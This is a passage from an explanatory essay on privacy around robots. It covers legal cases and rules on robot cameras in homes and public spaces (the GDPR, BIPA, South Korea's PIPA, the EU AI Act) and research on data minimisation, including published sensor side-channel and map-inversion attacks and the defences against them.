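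The exemption also has a physical limit, which the EU's Court of Justice set in a case about a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš. After attackers repeatedly broke his windows, he installed a fixed camera under the eaves of his house. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When somebody broke another window with a catapult, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera's legality. The Czech regulator found that Ryneš had broken data protection law. In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the court held that the household exemption doesn't cover video surveillance that takes in a public space, "even partially". The case concerned an older directive, but the GDPR uses the same words for the exemption.

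The camera could still be lawful without the exemption. The CJEU's press release *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014) says that a homeowner's interest in protecting family and property can justify filming without consent.

Ryneš's camera had a fixed view, so anybody could check what it recorded, but a robot's view changes whenever it moves. A humanoid that answers the front door may film the pavement for a few seconds, and on a literal reading of the judgment, its owner would fall outside the exemption for those seconds. But the court stressed that Ryneš's camera pointed outwards from his home, so the court might treat a robot's brief view of the street differently.

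Robot makers can't rely on the household exemption. The GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for processing personal data for household activities, according to *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* on gdpr-info.eu. If a robot sends its video to 1X, a guest in Europe may therefore have rights against 1X even if they have none against the host.

Some companies' terms make those rights harder to use. Liu and colleagues found that Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, describes the device's owner as the controller and itself as only a processor. If the household exemption covers the owner, nobody is left with a controller's full duties towards the guest. But a maker that uses recordings to train its own software is a controller for that use, even if it calls itself a processor, because it chose the purpose.

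### Firm limits or the owner's choice

Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that smart-home design should move beyond consent, and that lawmakers can't assume that people who depend on someone else are free to consent. A stronger version of this view would replace consent with firm limits on what any home robot may do. For example, a robot could be banned from storing a visitor's face template, sending a visitor's image to its maker for training, or following somebody who had told it to leave. Guests would get this protection without reading anything, and cleaners wouldn't have to risk their jobs by asking for it. These limits also fit contextual integrity, the idea that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the home rather than on whether somebody clicked "agree".

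The main objection is that firm limits override the choices of people who bought the robot and know what they want. Preferences varied widely among Li and colleagues' participants, some of whom accepted face recognition as long as the robot didn't keep their voices, while others wanted it to recognise only their voices. Several households that had refused to let the robot into a bathroom or bedroom reconsidered when they imagined it cleaning there. One woman said the company could have her data because she didn't care. A disabled person who lives alone may care more about having a fall noticed than about privacy in the bathroom, and a ban on cameras there wouldn't protect anyone else.

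This is a good argument when only the owner is recorded. It is much weaker when other people are recorded too, because owners can take risks with their own privacy but not with a guest's. The fairest division would let owners decide about their own data and set firm limits for everyone else's, but it is hard to apply because the same camera records both. A robot could follow the stricter rules whenever it detected more than one person, which wouldn't require it to recognise anybody. Makers would then lose training data from busy kitchens, and a guest alone in a room would still need some other protection.

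The Jordanian interviews also raise a problem for firm limits. Employers there treated whatever the law didn't forbid as permitted, so they and robot companies could treat any use missing from a list of bans as permitted too. Companies can also add features to a robot faster than lawmakers can add to the list. A lens cover that anybody in the room can close doesn't depend on how people read the law, although a cleaner who closes it may still have to explain why to her employer.

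## What is owed to people a robot passes in public?

On 9 October 2026, two Chicago men filed proposed class actions in Cook County against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, whose robots deliver food on the city's pavements. Both lawsuits rely on BIPA, the Illinois biometrics law, which requires written notice and consent before a company collects a scan of somebody's face or hand. The fullest account is Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* in the Chicago Sun-Times.

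Two customers have sued delivery robot companies, according to TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization*. Mitchell Breidinger, who received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025, sued Coco. Barry Schain, who received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, sued Serve. Neither had asked for a robot. They allege that cameras and LiDAR measured their faces and hands in three dimensions as they unlocked the compartment and took out their food, and that the robots also scan the faces, hands and bodies of passers-by. Breidinger alleges that Coco shares data with OpenAI for AI training, and Schain alleges that Serve licenses video and LiDAR data to other companies for the same purpose.

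Both companies deny the allegations. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, said the company had "not collected biometric data in Chicago" and so had never shared any. Serve said its robots use sensors to navigate safely, and that it doesn't use the data to identify individuals and didn't design its systems to do so. Neither company appears to have answered the complaints in court yet, and no judge appears to have ruled on them.

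### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

Coco's denial is a factual claim that a court could test by examining what the robots store. But whether it is true depends on what Coco means by "biometric data". A company that counts only templates as biometric data could make the same denial while holding point clouds of its customers' hands.

Serve's denial is about use and design. That wouldn't be enough under the reading of BIPA in the Apple Photos case, where the question was whether the company *could* identify someone from a scan. Under the reading in Zellmer's case against Facebook, Serve would win if its data can't identify anybody, but Serve hasn't claimed that. Both rulings came from federal courts, and neither binds a judge in Cook County.

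McDonald's made the stronger claim when a customer sued, alleging that its automated drive-through had captured his biometric information when he ordered. According to Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), the company argued that its system recognised speech but could not recognise speakers. Shortly after McDonald's asked the court for judgment on this basis, the two sides agreed to drop the case. Jones Day was defending McDonald's, and an agreed dismissal sets no precedent. Still, Serve would need the same kind of evidence about what its system can do.

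The Chicago plaintiffs may first have to show that their complaints are detailed enough. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action accusing Northwestern University's photographers of capturing the biometrics of people at its events, though Law360 reported that the plaintiff could try again with more detailed allegations. Such details are hard to give about a robot, because a customer can see its sensors but not what its software computes from their data.

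If the cases proceed, the plaintiffs must show that the robots produced scans of hand or face geometry, since BIPA excludes ordinary photographs. They would have to show the same about whatever data went to OpenAI or Serve's licensees. The companies might also argue that customers agreed to data collection or private arbitration in the delivery apps' terms.

That last defence wouldn't work against passers-by, who agreed to nothing. But they have the least evidence of anyone these robots record, because someone who walked past a robot has no receipt to prove it and may not know which company's robot it was. They are also the largest group recorded. *Human interactions with delivery drones in public spaces* points out that bystanders are likely to meet delivery robots more often than the people receiving deliveries do, and that research on drones has mostly neglected bystanders.

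### The argument that nobody has privacy on a street

People who walk down a street let strangers see their faces, their clothes and their companions. On one view, a robot that films them records nothing they haven't already shown. The US Supreme Court made a version of this argument in Katz v. United States (1967), when it wrote that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government, doesn't protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". A practical argument for the same view is that journalists, tourists and people who film the police all depend on being able to record in public without asking everyone in view.

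Being recorded in public is different from being seen there. In 1995, a council's security camera in Brentwood, England, filmed Geoffrey Peck on the street with a knife, shortly after he had tried to kill himself. The camera's operator alerted the police, who helped him. The council later released the pictures, which appeared in newspapers and on television. In Peck v. the United Kingdom (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right to respect for private life, partly because far more people saw him than would have seen him on the street. Peck objected to the release of the pictures, not to the camera itself.

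A company with many robots can also combine its recordings. Suppose someone walks to and from work 22 days a month and meets one of a company's robots on one walk in five. The company then records them about nine times a month, each time with a date and a place. Together, these recordings may show roughly where the person works and when they leave. To connect them, the company would have to recognise the person each time by their face, their walk or perhaps just a distinctive coat.

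An American court has accepted a similar argument against the police. Baltimore hired a company to fly planes over the city and photograph most of it every second in daylight, with each person visible only as a dot. In Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department (2021), a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant because they could identify people by tracking the dots' movements. Delivery robots cover much less ground than the planes did. Coco and Serve operated all of Chicago's roughly 100 delivery robots, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. The argument from combination therefore mostly concerns what a much larger fleet could do. The Baltimore ruling also limits only the police, not a company that studies its own recordings.

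Pedestrians also can't refuse the way a guest can, by asking a host to unplug the robot, because they have no such relationship with Serve. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reported for CNN that on 14 October 2026 police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, for standing in front of a delivery robot. Marvin had made a habit of delaying the robots for a few minutes. She was protesting about who gets to use public space rather than about cameras, and stopping a robot does much more than opt out of its recording. But it is hard to name a gentler way to refuse that a robot would detect. Crossing the road works for some people, though not for someone waiting at a bus stop.

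The same problem comes up indoors. The website HRI Value Compass summarises focus groups and a scoping review (a survey of the research in a field) on the values at stake around robots. Privacy covered more topics than any other value. In the summary, consent is spread over time and over many people. According to it, robots in hospitals and care homes may monitor bystanders who can't avoid being there. In another example, a robot works with a small group of pupils while other children are nearby. Most of the examples come from schools and care, where staff at least know who is in the building. A delivery company doesn't know who its robots will pass, so it would find consent even harder to get.

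None of this shows that filming on a street is always wrong. People can't refuse to let strangers look at them either, and a delivery robot has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them. But permission to look doesn't cover keeping the recording, combining it with others or licensing it to another company. Each of those needs its own justification beyond the fact that the person was in public.

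### When the police want the video

In September 2023, 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* revealed that Serve had given video to the Los Angeles police after two men tried to steal one of its robots. Emails that 404 Media got through a public records request show that an employee, later identified as the robot's remote driver, emailed the video to an officer in March 2023. They also show that Serve uploaded footage in July in connection with a subpoena. Courts convicted both men, and a detective on the case said that police couldn't have identified them without the video.

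A theft victim can reasonably give evidence to the police, but it is harder to say what else Serve would hand over. The company said it regularly deletes its camera feeds unless it has to keep them or has compelling safety or security concerns, but it didn't say how long it keeps them. The only video its privacy policy mentioned at the time was what users posted themselves. The policy let Serve share information with the police whenever it thought this necessary to protect itself, people who interact with it, or the public. Chris Gilliard, a surveillance researcher, asked 404 Media whether Serve would refuse if police wanted to watch a particular area.

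The Los Angeles Police Department said it receives robot footage only when the robot company is the victim of a crime (Quintana, 2023, *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"*). This describes the department's practice in 2023, not a legal limit. Police could still receive a lot of footage, because robot companies are victims fairly often. Serve had told police about a driver who repeatedly rammed one of its robots, and Coco had written to them about people who blocked its robots or tried to break into them. A robot's cameras would probably also record the face of a protester who stood in front of it.

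In a later case, by contrast, a robotaxi's recordings did not lead police to a suspect. Early in 2026 a thief took a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole some men's shorts and left in the same car. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that police served a warrant in April for the account details and the video. Waymo had already deleted the interior recordings, and it blurs faces in the exterior ones. The account details didn't lead to a suspect either.

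The police had legal authority in both cities, but what they got depended on what the company had kept. Waymo's practice helped someone get away with theft, and the result would have been much worse if the passenger had hurt somebody. But the practice also protects everyone else who passed the car that day, including from requests they would never hear about. American law generally lets a company volunteer its own recordings to the police, and a pedestrian in the background of a video has little chance to object. If the police told a company where to send its robots, a court might treat the company as acting for the government and apply the Fourth Amendment.

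### Robots that patrol

Delivery companies can say that their robots record people only because people are in the way, but operators of security robots can't, because those robots are there to watch people.

From September 2023 until early 2024, New York's police tested a K5, a wheeled security robot from the American company Knightscope, in the Times Square subway station at night. The city said the robot would record video but wouldn't use face recognition. In 2021 Singapore tried out a robot called Xavier in a busy neighbourhood. It looked for behaviour such as smoking where it was banned, illegal street selling and gatherings larger than the pandemic rules allowed, and alerted officers at a control centre.

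Xavier could affect how people behaved without identifying them. Someone who sees the robot coming may put out a cigarette, as intended, but may also leave a group of friends or a protest. A human guard has much the same effect, but people can ask a guard what the problem is, and the guard will forget most of them by the end of the shift. A robot's recordings can show minor misbehaviour to someone who was never there.

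The setting matters a great deal. A security robot in a locked warehouse at night records few people, most of whom know they shouldn't be there or have been told about the robot by their employer. The same model in a public square records everyone who crosses it, nearly all of whom have done nothing to justify being recorded. A security robot's purpose is at least obvious, whereas a delivery robot whose video goes to the police does a similar job without looking as though it does.

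### South Korea's rule for cameras that move

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has a rule for this kind of camera. It defines a mobile visual data processing device as one that a person can wear or carry, or that "can be attached to or mounted on a movable object" (Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Act*). The government decree quoted in Prighter's *Enforcement Decree* specifies that smart glasses and phones count, and a camera on a delivery robot fits the Act's wording.

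Article 25-2 bans anyone operating such a device for work from filming people in public places if the images amount to personal information, unless an exception applies. Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices* describes the most relevant exception. A company may film people if it has clearly told them and they haven't said they refuse, as long as the filming stays within reasonable limits and is unlikely to infringe their rights unduly.

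Under the Article, operators can give this notice through light, sound or signboards. If they can't easily tell the people being filmed, as with a drone overhead, the decree says they may post the notice on a website instead. Another paragraph forbids filming inside places such as toilets and changing rooms, with narrow exceptions for emergencies.

The Korean rule treats silence as permission, whereas European consent rules require people to actively agree. The Korean rule is more practical on pavements, where a robot could not collect a signature from everyone it passes. But it works only if people can refuse and the robot can detect their refusal. If a woman held up her hand and said "don't film me", the rule would no longer cover a robot that kept filming her. But if the robot stopped filming altogether, it might run into her.

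The company might not need this exception. Article 25-2 also allows filming on any of the general grounds for collecting personal data in Article 15, which include a company's legitimate interest if it clearly outweighs the person's rights. A robot maker could argue that avoiding collisions meets that test, and could then keep measuring someone who had refused. This seems fair for navigation, but the argument would be much harder to make for training data.

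The rule dates from a March 2023 amendment. *PIPA (Personal Information Protection Act) in South Korea* (2026), a legal guide from July, still lists that amendment as the Act's latest major change. Recording Law's *South Korea Data Privacy Laws* (2026) reports a further amendment in 2026 that raised the maximum fine to 10% of a company's revenue. The two guides are hard to reconcile, but the reported change concerns penalties rather than the rule on filming.

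### Europe's balancing test and its limit on police

The GDPR has no special rule for moving cameras. A company whose robots film a European street can't use the household exemption and can't realistically get consent, so it will usually rely on legitimate interest under Article 6. The company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people recorded must not override that interest. Whether they do depends partly on what those people reasonably expect, and children's interests get extra weight.

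Each purpose needs its own test. Suppose a delivery robot detects a boy on a scooter. The company has an interest in not hitting him, the robot can't avoid him without measuring where he is, and he benefits too, so this use passes easily. If the company also keeps a minute of video after a collision in case of a claim, that probably passes too, provided it deletes the video once the claim is over. Now suppose it keeps the boy's face so it can license the video to another company. Licensing is a lawful business, but blurred or staged video might serve nearly as well, and few parents expect their son to end up in a training set because a delivery robot passed him. The company could still argue that this use passes, but it would have to explain why it needs his face.

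Under the GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A passer-by would have to tell the company where and when the robot recorded them, and probably what they looked like. To honor the objection, a company that doesn't identify anyone would have to search its video for that person. The GDPR doesn't require companies to collect extra data just to make such requests possible, so the right will often be useless unless the person supplies these details.

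Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places. Exceptions allow police to search for particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each case beforehand.

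A police robot that compared everyone in a station with a list of wanted people would therefore break the Act unless one of those exceptions applied, but one that only filmed the station would not. The ban also doesn't cover a search of yesterday's video, which the Act treats as high-risk and regulates separately. It doesn't cover a shopping centre that checks faces against its own list of shoplifters either, though the GDPR's general prohibition on biometric identification may still prevent this.

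| | South Korea's Article 25-2 | GDPR, legitimate interest | AI Act's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Anyone filming in public for work with a mobile camera | Any controller that relies on this ground | Police and those acting for them |
| What it restricts | Filming people | Any use of personal data | Live identification at a distance |
| What a passer-by can do | Refuse, unless another ground applies | Object, usually afterwards | Nothing in advance, but a judge or authority must normally approve |

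Of the three rules, only the Korean one gives a passer-by a say at the moment of filming. The GDPR does more to limit how the footage is used later, because it makes the company justify each use separately. Those later limits matter more for a pedestrian who will never contact the company.

### Can notice work on a pavement?

European companies owe the people they film information as well as a justification. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. It held that a company that films people directly must give them the most important information at the time, for example on a sign, and can put the rest somewhere easy to find. The same reasoning should apply to a robot's camera.

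People have very little time to read a sign on a moving robot. A robot moving at 5 kilometres an hour and a pedestrian walking towards it at the same speed approach each other at about 2.8 metres a second. If the pedestrian can read the lettering from five metres away, they have less than two seconds, enough to read about seven words. If the camera can pick them out at 20 metres, it will have recorded them for more than five seconds before they can start reading.

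A recording light is visible from farther away, but delivery robots film almost constantly, so the light would always be on and people would learn from it only that a robot was there. It would be more informative if it changed when the robot did something unusual, such as saving a clip or letting a remote operator watch, and if every company used the same signal. The physical covers that people trusted most in the study by Windl and colleagues aren't an option, because a robot can't cover its cameras while moving through traffic.

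Visual signals also leave some people out. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), people with visual impairments described their experiences with mobile robots, and one found it especially distressing that others could watch him when he couldn't watch them. Several, thinking mainly of drones, wanted to know what a machine was recording and why. A beep would tell them that a robot was near, but not what it was recording or why, and many robots beeping all day would annoy other people.

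Researchers for *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) filmed people's reactions to a robot on the street, using a camera about five metres away from it. With an ethics committee's approval, they blurred people who happened to walk through the picture instead of seeking their consent. This is a sensible way to treat people who can't practically be asked, and it protected them whether or not they noticed the camera.

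A sign tells people that a company is filming, which is worth something, but it doesn't give them a reasonable way to avoid being filmed, and walking past it isn't agreement. So a company can't use a sign to justify keeping or licensing video that it couldn't justify otherwise. Cities are in a better position than pedestrians to insist on this. Chicago's pilot programme ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, according to GRASP Lab. The council could make limits on stored video a condition of renewal.

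Contact details are more useful than the other kinds of notice, because people can use them after the robot has gone. Florida requires delivery robots to carry the operator's name, contact information and a unique number. A passer-by could give the company that number, a time and a street corner, and the company could then find the right minute of video and delete it. But contact details only help if someone answers. In 2019 NBC News reported that a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on a K5 labelled "police" because a fight had broken out nearby. The button wasn't connected to the police department, and the robot told her to step out of the way.

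## What can data minimisation guarantee?

A robot company can't license, leak or hand over a recording that its robots never made. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires the personal data a company processes to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of that processing.

### How much depends on the purpose

Data minimisation sets no absolute cap on the volume of data. A lawyer's guide, Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, describes it as a review of the data against the company's stated purpose. Since the company writes that purpose, it has a lot of influence over its own limit.

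Suppose a vacuum's maker says it collects data to "avoid obstacles". The robot then has to locate a chair leg only for the few seconds it takes to pass. That doesn't require identifying who is sitting on the chair or sending anything to the maker. If the purpose is "improve our products", almost any recording could conceivably help, including a picture of the chair, the sitter's face, the sound of the television and three years of floor maps.

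European law restricts vague purposes. *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says a company should make its purposes explicit and settle them when it collects the data. Legiscope, a compliance software company, says "we might need it later" is not a purpose. It also reports that in January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice stopped a rail operator from making customers state whether they were Mr or Ms to buy a ticket. A court that strict would presumably also question a robot maker that collected kitchen videos for general improvement. But the maker could choose a more specific purpose, such as "train the robot to recognise household objects", and still justify collecting a great deal of video.

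The purpose of data or sensors can also change after they are introduced. This is called function creep, and it happens when, for example, a software update turns a vacuum's obstacle camera into a security camera. If the maker wants to reuse old recordings without new consent, the GDPR generally requires the new purpose to be compatible with the old one. The company itself decides whether it is, at least until somebody complains. Leaving out the hardware is a firmer limit, because no update can make a vacuum without a camera start filming.

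### The one firm guarantee

Information theory explains why missing data protect people better than a promise does. Let X be a fact about a person, such as who is sitting at the table. Let Y be what the robot's sensors capture, and Z whatever software later makes from Y. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. This result, called the data processing inequality, means that processing can't add information about a person that the sensors didn't capture. If nothing in Y depends on X, the right-hand side is zero, and no software, employee, thief or court order can reveal anything about X from the robot's data.

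A sensor that records only whether a room is occupied gives at most one bit of information per reading. Telling five household members apart takes about 2.3 bits, so a single reading isn't enough. But one reading a minute makes 1,440 a day, and a person who gets up at half past four for work will soon be distinguishable from the others.

The inequality limits what the data contain, and the data may contain far more than today's software can find. A stored recording can therefore reveal more as models improve, even if it is never altered.

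People can also combine the robot's data with other things they know. A height of 174 centimetres doesn't identify anyone on its own, but someone who knows that the three people in the house measure 160, 174 and 190 centimetres can tell whose height it is. If W is that outside knowledge, I(X; Z | W) can be much larger than I(X; Z).

Other devices may record what the robot doesn't. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, describes how Shah and colleagues used nearby smartphones to record a robot's noises and reconstruct its movements. In an operating theatre, such sounds might reveal which procedure the robot was helping with, even if the robot had recorded nothing.

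### A vacuum without a microphone

Leaving a sensor out is the strongest form of minimisation, but the robot loses the functions that depend on it. A robot vacuum without a camera runs over cables, and one without a microphone can't take spoken orders. Information can still leak through the remaining sensors, and designers can misjudge what those sensors pick up.

In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020) used the LiDAR of a Xiaomi Roborock vacuum to recognise spoken numbers, with a system they called LidarPhone. Sound from a loudspeaker makes nearby objects, such as a bin bag, vibrate slightly, which changes how much laser light returns to the robot. A spinning LiDAR unit hits the same spot only five times a second, far too rarely to follow speech. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the robot and could stop the spinning, which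 raised the rate to about 1,800 readings a second.

That was still too slow to play back an intelligible conversation, so the researchers instead trained software to identify which of ten digits a voice had said. It was right 91% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. LidarPhone also identified pieces of music, including the opening tunes of television news programmes, with about 90% accuracy.

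The 91% accuracy came from favourable conditions, with a subwoofer on the floor close to the bin. Without the subwoofer, accuracy fell to 57%. If errors are independent, an attacker would get a whole 16-digit card number right about 22% of the time at the higher accuracy, but only about once in 8,000 attempts at the lower one. The experiments used loudspeakers, not people talking in the room, and the attack as designed needed earlier recordings of the target's voice.

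LidarPhone is weak evidence that vacuums can overhear ordinary conversation, but it does show that a robot without a microphone can pick up some sound. Sami and colleagues proposed a hardware lock that would switch the laser off whenever the unit stopped spinning. They also wanted makers to give software coarser readings of the light's brightness, since the robot doesn't need brightness to measure distance. Both measures would minimise data inside the sensor.

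Researchers have since found more sensors that can act as microphones. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (2025) presents a radar eavesdropping system and reviews earlier methods that recovered sound from high-speed video, motion sensors and the tiny movements of a light bulb up to 35 metres away. The optical methods need a clear view of the vibrating object, and the motion sensors have to touch it. A maker would have to test every sensor on its robot, including any radar, before promising that the robot can't listen.

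### Fewer points, or distances only

A robot can also sense at lower resolution. The depth camera described earlier takes about 48 readings across a head two metres away. A sensor with the same view but a twentieth as many points in each direction would take two or three, which is enough to detect a person and steer round them but too few to measure the shape of their head.

With the coarse sensor, neighbouring points are more than 6 centimetres apart at two metres, so the robot may miss a thin chair leg until it gets close. The sensor also reveals more about people at short range. At half a metre it takes about ten readings across a head, and software can combine many images from slightly different positions into a finer model. Height and walking speed remain easy to measure.

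A high-resolution depth camera without colour doesn't record skin tone, printed names or what is on the television, but it does record the shape of the head. The MRI study described earlier matched people to their photographs from that shape, so recording only depth protects privacy less than it may seem to.

Where the reduction happens also matters. A low-resolution sensor never captures the detail. If software shrinks the picture from a high-resolution camera, the camera has still captured the detail, and an update could stop the shrinking.

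### Keeping the map and deleting the pictures

A robot that navigates by camera can delete its pictures and keep only a map. Software finds distinctive spots, such as the corner of a door frame, and locates each one by comparing pictures taken from different places. For each spot it stores the position, sometimes the colour, and a descriptor, which is a list of numbers summarising how the small patch around the spot looked. The robot later recognises its surroundings by matching new descriptors with stored ones. To a person, the map looks like a cloud of dots.

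Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions*, turned such maps back into pictures. They trained three neural networks on maps and photographs of hundreds of rooms and landmarks. The first predicted which points would be visible from a chosen position, the second produced a rough colour picture, and the third sharpened it. The networks produced recognisable pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms and classrooms that were not in the training data. They could also show a room from positions where no camera had been, making a virtual tour possible.

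The researchers measured how closely each result resembled the real photograph on a scale where identical pictures score 1. These are their averages for indoor scenes:

| What the map kept for each point | Similarity to the real picture |
|---|---|
| Position, descriptor and colour | 0.594 |
| Position and colour | 0.546 |
| Position and descriptor | 0.539 |
| Position only | 0.197 |

Removing 80% of the map's points but keeping everything else hardly helped, since the score fell only to 0.542. It helped a lot to remove the descriptors and colours, but a camera-guided robot needs the descriptors to work out where it is. The floor plan from a vacuum's spinning LiDAR has no descriptors or colours, so this attack hardly applies to it, though the plan still shows how large the home is and how many rooms it has.

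This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the descriptors still contained much of the pictures' information in a form people couldn't read.

### Hiding points in lines

In the same year, Speciale, Schönberger and colleagues proposed a defence in *Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization* (2019). They replaced each point in the map with a line through it in a random direction. Because the point could be anywhere on its line, the networks had no positions to work from. A camera can still locate itself with such a map, but it needs at least six matches instead of three because a line constrains the camera's position less than a point does. The paper mentions iRobot's Roomba as a device that continuously maps its surroundings, often without users' knowledge.

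A single line doesn't reveal where along it the original point lies. But *How Privacy-Preserving are Line Clouds?* (Chelani, Kahl and Sattler, 2021) found that neighbouring lines can help locate the point, because points in a room lie close together on walls and furniture, and the lines through two neighbouring points tend to come closest to each other near those points. In nearly 80% of a million simulated pairs of lines, the position estimated from the neighbour's line was closer to the true point than the neighbouring point was.

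Chelani and colleagues combined many such estimates to recover indoor points with a median error of 1 to 3 centimetres. They then ran Pittaluga's networks on the recovered points, and the resulting pictures showed cushions, shoes and a football club's flag. Storing fewer lines protected the room better than the disguise alone did. The pictures showed no meaningful detail when a map kept 5% of the lines or fewer, and earlier tests had found that a camera could still locate itself accurately with 5 to 10% of them.

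Later results have mostly favoured the attackers. In *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information*, Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to all the geometric disguises then in the literature, including one that swaps coordinates between points. Their software learned from the descriptors which points had been neighbours.

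*Revisiting Geometric Obfuscation with Dual Convergent Lines for Privacy-Preserving Image Queries* (Kim, Moon and Hong, April 2026) proposes a new disguise for the images a device sends to a server. It replaces each point in the image with a line through one of two fixed spots, at the top and bottom of the image. The known attack, which tries to recover the points' positions, then tends to find those spots instead. In a test with 1,500 simulated points, the attack placed only 8 within 30 pixels of their true positions. That is good evidence that the disguise resists this attack, but earlier disguises also looked safe until somebody designed an attack for them. Kim and colleagues describe guaranteed privacy for such images as an open question.

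### Outlines and stick figures

Another way to keep only derived data is to reduce each picture to outlines. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (Panek, Beliansky and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that lacks the computing power to work out its own position and relies on a server to do it. The researchers tested sending the server only the borders between the regions of a picture. In daytime outdoor scenes, the server located 74.0% of these outline pictures to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, compared with 84.7% of the originals.

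The outlines hide a car's colour and a person's identity, but still show that a car or a person is there. Large lettering can also stay readable unless the software deliberately skips it. Kim and colleagues cite recent work in which an image generator rebuilt detailed pictures from maps of labelled regions. Such pictures don't necessarily mean that the maps fail to protect privacy, because under the data processing inequality the generator cannot recover information the maps have lost. If many different faces produce the same outline, the generator has to invent a face, and the result can be detailed but wrong. It may get a sofa right, because the outline and its position in the room already reveal a lot about it.

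The equivalent for people is a stick figure. Software marks joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees, often 17 of them, and deletes the picture. With three coordinates per joint, 51 numbers replace the millions of pixels in each image from NEO's cameras. The stick figure is enough to detect a fall or keep a robot arm clear of somebody's elbow, but not to tell whether the person is holding a knife or a spoon.

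Stick figures reveal how people move, as well as their height and proportions. In the virtual reality study described earlier, software recognised players from their head and hand movements alone. Stick figures recorded in a kitchen are noisier than that data, but they cover more of the body, and the software may only have to distinguish between five household members.

### Blurring faces and disguising voices

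Hiding people in otherwise complete pictures barely affects some tasks. When Panek and colleagues painted over people and vehicles, the server could work out where the pictures were taken about as well as it could with the originals, because people are rarely useful landmarks. Hiding people causes more difficulty when the robot has to respond to a person, for example by checking whether they are looking at the cup it is handing them.

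Ordinary blurring and pixelation are poor protection. Panek and colleagues treat both as unsafe because software can recover the original image. An attacker who suspects that a blurred guest is one of ten people may not need to recover it, because they can blur photographs of all ten in the same way and see which looks most similar. Painting over the face in a solid colour, or replacing it with a computer-generated one, is better because it removes the real pixels from the stored copy.

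Obscuring faces in images works only if the software finds every face. A robot that films a guest for ten minutes at 30 images a second takes 18,000 images. If the software misses the face in one image in 1,000, 18 clear images remain, and one may be enough to make a biometric template. Ecovacs's promise to blur human shapes before uploading images also depends on the software finding every shape.

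Voice anonymisation usually separates what somebody said from how their voice sounds, then generates the same words in another voice. The robot can still follow an order in the new voice, but it can't tell who gave it. An attacker with the same software can disguise recordings of known speakers and train a recognition system on the results. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research contest for voice anonymisation, followed its 2024 round with a contest for attackers. The best entries recognised disguised speakers noticeably better than the organisers' own attack had. Even a perfect disguise leaves the words unchanged, so someone who says their name and the date of a hospital appointment on the phone still identifies themselves.

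### What an ordinary room reveals

Even if the software removes every face and voice, the images still show the room. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, can draw conclusions from the room.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, gathered 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked several models and 60 human volunteers to infer private facts about the people who made the videos, and the models did significantly better on every kind of fact. Hiding people should make physical traits and jobs harder to infer, because those inferences depended most on seeing the person. Inferences about income drew on the surrounding objects, which stay visible when people are blurred. The models' explanations were often unreliable, so a company couldn't simply ask a model which objects to remove.

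It is less clear how well models can guess income. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on invented social media profiles, and the best score was about 78 for occupation but below 6 for income. However, people seldom mention their income online, whereas a home robot can film their furniture, fridge and unopened letters. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) lists living environment among the clues to income, and its test set includes pictures with no identifiable person. In *Through Their Eyes* (2025), a participant suggested that a model could infer a family's income from Nordic furniture in a home video, but the study recorded people's beliefs, not the models' accuracy.

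These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably infer more. A robot also supplies more than one picture, and *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites studies in which combining several images produced a more detailed profile of someone. A year of pictures shows when a baby arrived, whether the number of pills went up and how often the family goes away, whereas a single picture of a cot, a pill box or a packed suitcase means little.

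### Deleting after a set time

Deletion is the weakest of these methods because the robot or its maker has already held the full recording. It is also the easiest to add and barely affects the robot's operation, but the maker loses evidence for accident claims and examples of rare failures.

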